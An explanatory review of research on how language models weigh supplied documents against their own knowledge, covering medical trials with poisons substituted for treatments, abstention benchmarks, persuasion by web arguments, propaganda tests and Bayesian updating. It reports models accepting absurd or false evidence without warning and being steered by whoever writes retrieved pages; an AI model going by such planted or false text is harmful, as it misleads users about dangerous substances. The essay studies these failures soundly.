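Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested models on false medical evidence. They started with 203 questions that compare a treatment with an alternative, such as a placebo. Each question came with reports of clinical trials and an expert answer, which was that the outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment. GPT-5-mini then replaced the treatment throughout the question and the reports with one of these:

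- an invented word
- a real treatment, usually for a different condition
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a poison or illegal drug, such as mustard gas or heroin

The rest of the text, including the results, stayed the same. This produced 809 altered cases.

The nine models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini, three Llama models, two OLMo models, Qwen2.5 7B and HuatuoGPT-o1, which has extra medical training. They could also answer "uncertain". Mo and colleagues measured how often the models did, and how often they gave the original expert answer. In an altered case, giving that answer usually means treating the replacement as a real treatment.

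Without the trial reports, the models answered "uncertain" more often about the replacements than about the real treatments. With the reports, they answered much as they had for the real treatments, even when the replacement was a poison. Telling them to be sceptical helped only a little. Under that instruction, replacing the treatment raised each model's rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average. Checks of the outputs found no refusals on safety grounds.

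According to an LLM judge, once the models had the trial reports, they also almost never said explicitly that something was wrong with the treatment, and up to 80% of the outputs about poisons showed no sign that the model had noticed. In a further test on two small models, a separate model flagged implausible evidence in advance. This made the small models somewhat more aware of the problem, but they still tended to accept the evidence.

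The missing warnings are stronger evidence of a fault than the answers are. The questions were about what "these studies" showed, so "higher" could be an accurate report of an absurd trial. Accepting an invented word as a drug name is also reasonable, since new drugs often have unfamiliar names. Some models partly detected the edits. When "hammer" replaced ibuprofen in a trial on children's ear infections, Qwen wrote "hammer (ibuprofen)" and answered accordingly. Mo and colleagues say that following the context is usually desirable and that it is unclear when models should stop doing so. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and at least one newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, has been much more likely to question odd documents.

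### What happened to "toaster"?

Mo and colleagues also examined how Qwen2.5 7B internally represented one replacement, "toaster". They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the model's representations of 50 everyday objects from those of 50 treatments, with each term shown on its own. The classifier was right about 95% of the time. They then applied it to each mention of "toaster" in the altered trial reports.

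After about six mentions, the classifier consistently identified "toaster" as a treatment. This didn't happen when "toaster" replaced random nouns in unrelated sentences from trials, so medical language alone can't explain it. The representation of "toaster" also took about six mentions to settle, while the real treatment's representation changed little and settled by the second mention.

Mo and colleagues conclude that the evidence overwrote the model's prior knowledge of toasters. But the representation may instead reflect how the reports use the word "toaster", as the name for whatever the patients received. Someone reading about a racehorse called Toaster makes a similar adjustment without forgetting what a toaster is. Giving the model the reports and then asking it what toasters are for would help decide between these explanations. The analysis also covers only one word in one model.

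### Answering and abstaining on the same question

Mo and colleagues tested whether models follow unreliable text, whereas Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, tested whether models decline to answer when the text doesn't contain the answer. They paired each of 3,344 questions with a sufficient context and an insufficient one. One question asks when Massachusetts first required children to go to school. The sufficient context says that compulsory education began there in 1852, while the insufficient one omits the place and the year. The researchers told the models to answer only from the context and otherwise reply "I don't know".

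The strict score is:

P(correct answer with the sufficient context and abstention with the insufficient one)

A looser version also accepts a wrong answer with the sufficient context, as long as the model abstains with the insufficient one.

A model that ignores the context will either answer both times or abstain both times, so it will fail every pair. Even a model that has memorized every answer would score zero. It would be right every time the context is sufficient, but it would also answer "1852" when the passage doesn't give the year.

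Zhang and colleagues tested 39 models, including these (averages over four groups of questions, in percent):

| Model | Correct with sufficient context | Abstains with insufficient context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, with reasoning | 78.4 | 82.7 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, without reasoning | 78.5 | 72.2 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.2 | 70.8 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, with reasoning | 81.4 | 43.4 | 33.8 |
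| OLMo 3 7B | 37.9 | 87.8 | 32.4 |

Qwen3.5 9B had the highest strict score. Of the 39 models, 35 were clearly more likely to answer without enough evidence than to abstain when they had enough. Reasoning made Qwen3.6 slightly better at answering and much worse at abstaining.

In every row above, the score for getting both halves right is within two points of the product of the scores for each half, roughly what we'd expect if success on one half were unrelated to success on the other. Zhang and colleagues instead take the low scores for getting both right as a sign that doing well on each half doesn't carry over to the pair.

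They also link the unsupported answers to parametric knowledge. But in every model family, fewer than half of these answers matched the expected one, so many were guesses or false memories. This share somewhat understates memory use, because some questions came with false contexts and a false expected answer. With those contexts, Qwen3.5 9B gave the expected answer 52.3% of the time, compared with 87.1% for the true versions. The benchmark therefore rewards strict adherence to the context, whether or not it is true.

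Training can also teach a model to abstain based on the wrong cue. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on sufficient contexts for questions that need several facts and insufficient contexts for questions that need only one. The model then abstained on 61.7% of the one-fact questions even when the context was sufficient, and answered 63.4% of the multi-fact questions even when it was insufficient. It had apparently learned to use the type of question to decide whether to answer. Training on both a sufficient and an insufficient context for each question largely fixed this.

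### The case for following the text

A model that strictly follows the supplied document is predictable. If an answer is wrong, the user can find the error in the document and fix it there, which is much harder if the model has mixed in information from its training. But this doesn't help a user who can't tell that the answer is wrong. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) gives the example of Google's search engine, which in May 2024 advised people to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day. The system had retrieved a joke on a forum and a satirical article, and its answers were faithful to them.

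Adherence also lets a model use new information, which is often why the text is supplied. Tarnwick's harbour may have silted up last winter, and a model that rejects anything surprising would reject the memo that reports it. But errors are surprising too, so the model needs some idea of how reliable the source is to tell new information from a mistake.

Finally, adherence gives users control. A tenant who uploads a lease has chosen the source and expects it to determine the answer. When the user has chosen the source, I find this the most convincing argument for adherence.

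In a web search, though, other people wrote the pages, and a model that adheres strictly to them gives those people control over the answer. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested nine models with arguments about contested issues, such as school uniforms, and all nine changed their stance on many of the issues. Triedman and Shmatikov take no position on how open-minded a model should be, but point out that their open-mindedness score also measures how easily someone could manipulate the model.

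### The case for weighing the text against prior knowledge

A model that uses its own knowledge can catch errors such as the leaflet's 40 tablets, but that knowledge also contains errors. Without supplied text, a Qwen model in Pham and Tran's study answered 43.4% of questions correctly and 44.6% incorrectly. On a set of questions about housing law, where the model's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, their method for weighing the model's knowledge against the text did worse than using the text alone.

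Prior knowledge can also protect against manipulation. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. But a model can also reject true reports that conflict with its prior knowledge, and it may judge sources poorly. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites a large test in which models were barely better than chance at recognising reliable sources, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability.

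The argument from harm is that even a small chance of a dangerous error justifies caution. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study of 20 models whose safety filters couldn't reliably tell true medical claims from invented ones written in clinical language. But a model can be cautious without misreporting a document. Someone investigating a fraudulent trial needs to know exactly what the trial's report claims, and a model can state those claims accurately and add a warning.

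### How far should a belief move?

Bayes' rule gives the right amount of change if we know how plausible a claim was beforehand and how reliable its source is:

odds after the claim = odds before × P(source makes the claim if it is true) / P(source makes the claim if it is false)

Suppose a memo says that Tarnwick's harbour is too shallow for the ferry. A careful surveyor would write this 95% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. For a careless surveyor, the figures are 60% and 40%. The probability that the harbour is too shallow is then:

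| Before the memo | After the careful surveyor's memo | After the careless surveyor's memo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 68% | 14% |
| 50% | 95% | 60% |

In the middle row, the odds start at 1 to 9. The careful surveyor's memo multiplies them by 95/5 = 19, which gives 19 to 9, or a probability of 68%.

A claim shouldn't change a belief if the source would make that claim equally often whether or not it was true, and it justifies certainty only if the source never makes it falsely. Most sources fall somewhere in between, so a belief should usually change, but by less than the largest possible amount.

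If the chance of running aground starts at 10%, the careful surveyor's memo should reverse the verdict that the ferry can probably dock. The careless surveyor's memo should raise the chance only to 14%, which leaves the verdict unchanged. A corruption test that measured only the verdict would therefore show no sensitivity to the careless memo, even in a model that reasoned perfectly. A captain might still measure the depth after reading that memo, because a 14% chance of running aground is high.

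Models seem to give less weight to hearsay. Jhang introduced the same new information with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", and asked models for probabilities. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and setup, the probabilities moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less in the expected direction with the second wording. We can't tell whether this discount is the right size, because the data include only the direction in which each probability should move. In some setups, hearsay also made the probabilities move in the wrong direction more often, which discounting alone wouldn't cause.

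Pham and Tran use the same reasoning to argue against any fixed rule. They score a model by its share of right answers minus its share of wrong ones. If a share π of documents is right, a model that always follows them scores π − (1 − π) = 2π − 1. That is 0.8 when 90% of the documents are right and −0.6 when 20% are.

The size of a disagreement between a passage and a model doesn't show which is right. Pham and Tran examined AdaCAD, a decoding method that amplifies a passage more when it changes the model's word probabilities more. With false passages, the average amplification was almost the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or not (0.367). On questions that Llama 3.1 8B could answer unaided, it gave wrong answers after 69.7% of false passages with AdaCAD, compared with 19.9% with ordinary decoding.

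### Stating the claim and flagging the conflict

A model can often serve all three aims in one response. It could say that the leaflet gives a maximum of 40 tablets a day, that the usual maximum is 4, and that the patient should ask a pharmacist before taking more. This reports the source accurately, gives the more likely answer and warns the patient. It also lets the reader find the mistake if the model is wrong and the leaflet is right, which a silent correction would prevent.

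Pham and Tran built a system that writes out the information in the document, what the model learned in training and whether the two conflict, then picks an answer or abstains. The user supplies the expected share of correct documents. With a Qwen model, the system's percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones was 45.3, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. The system has several other components, so this result doesn't show how much writing out the information from both sources helped.

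Flagging conflicts has drawbacks. A form with one box for the dose can't hold two answers, and people would learn to ignore the warnings if too many were false alarms.

Semantic shift can also penalise a model for flagging conflicts. Suppose the Tarnwick memo described a famous harbour, and two models knew both its depth and the year its café opened. After each edit, one model accepts the memo without comment, while the other points out the error. Their net shifts might be (with invented numbers):

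| Model | Depth edited | Café's opening year edited | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the memo | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Points out errors | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The second model gets half the first model's final score because its output also notes that the year is wrong, which a reader might find useful. A tester can avoid this penalty by separately scoring whether the output reports the memo's claim correctly, what it concludes about the ferry, and whether it warns the reader.
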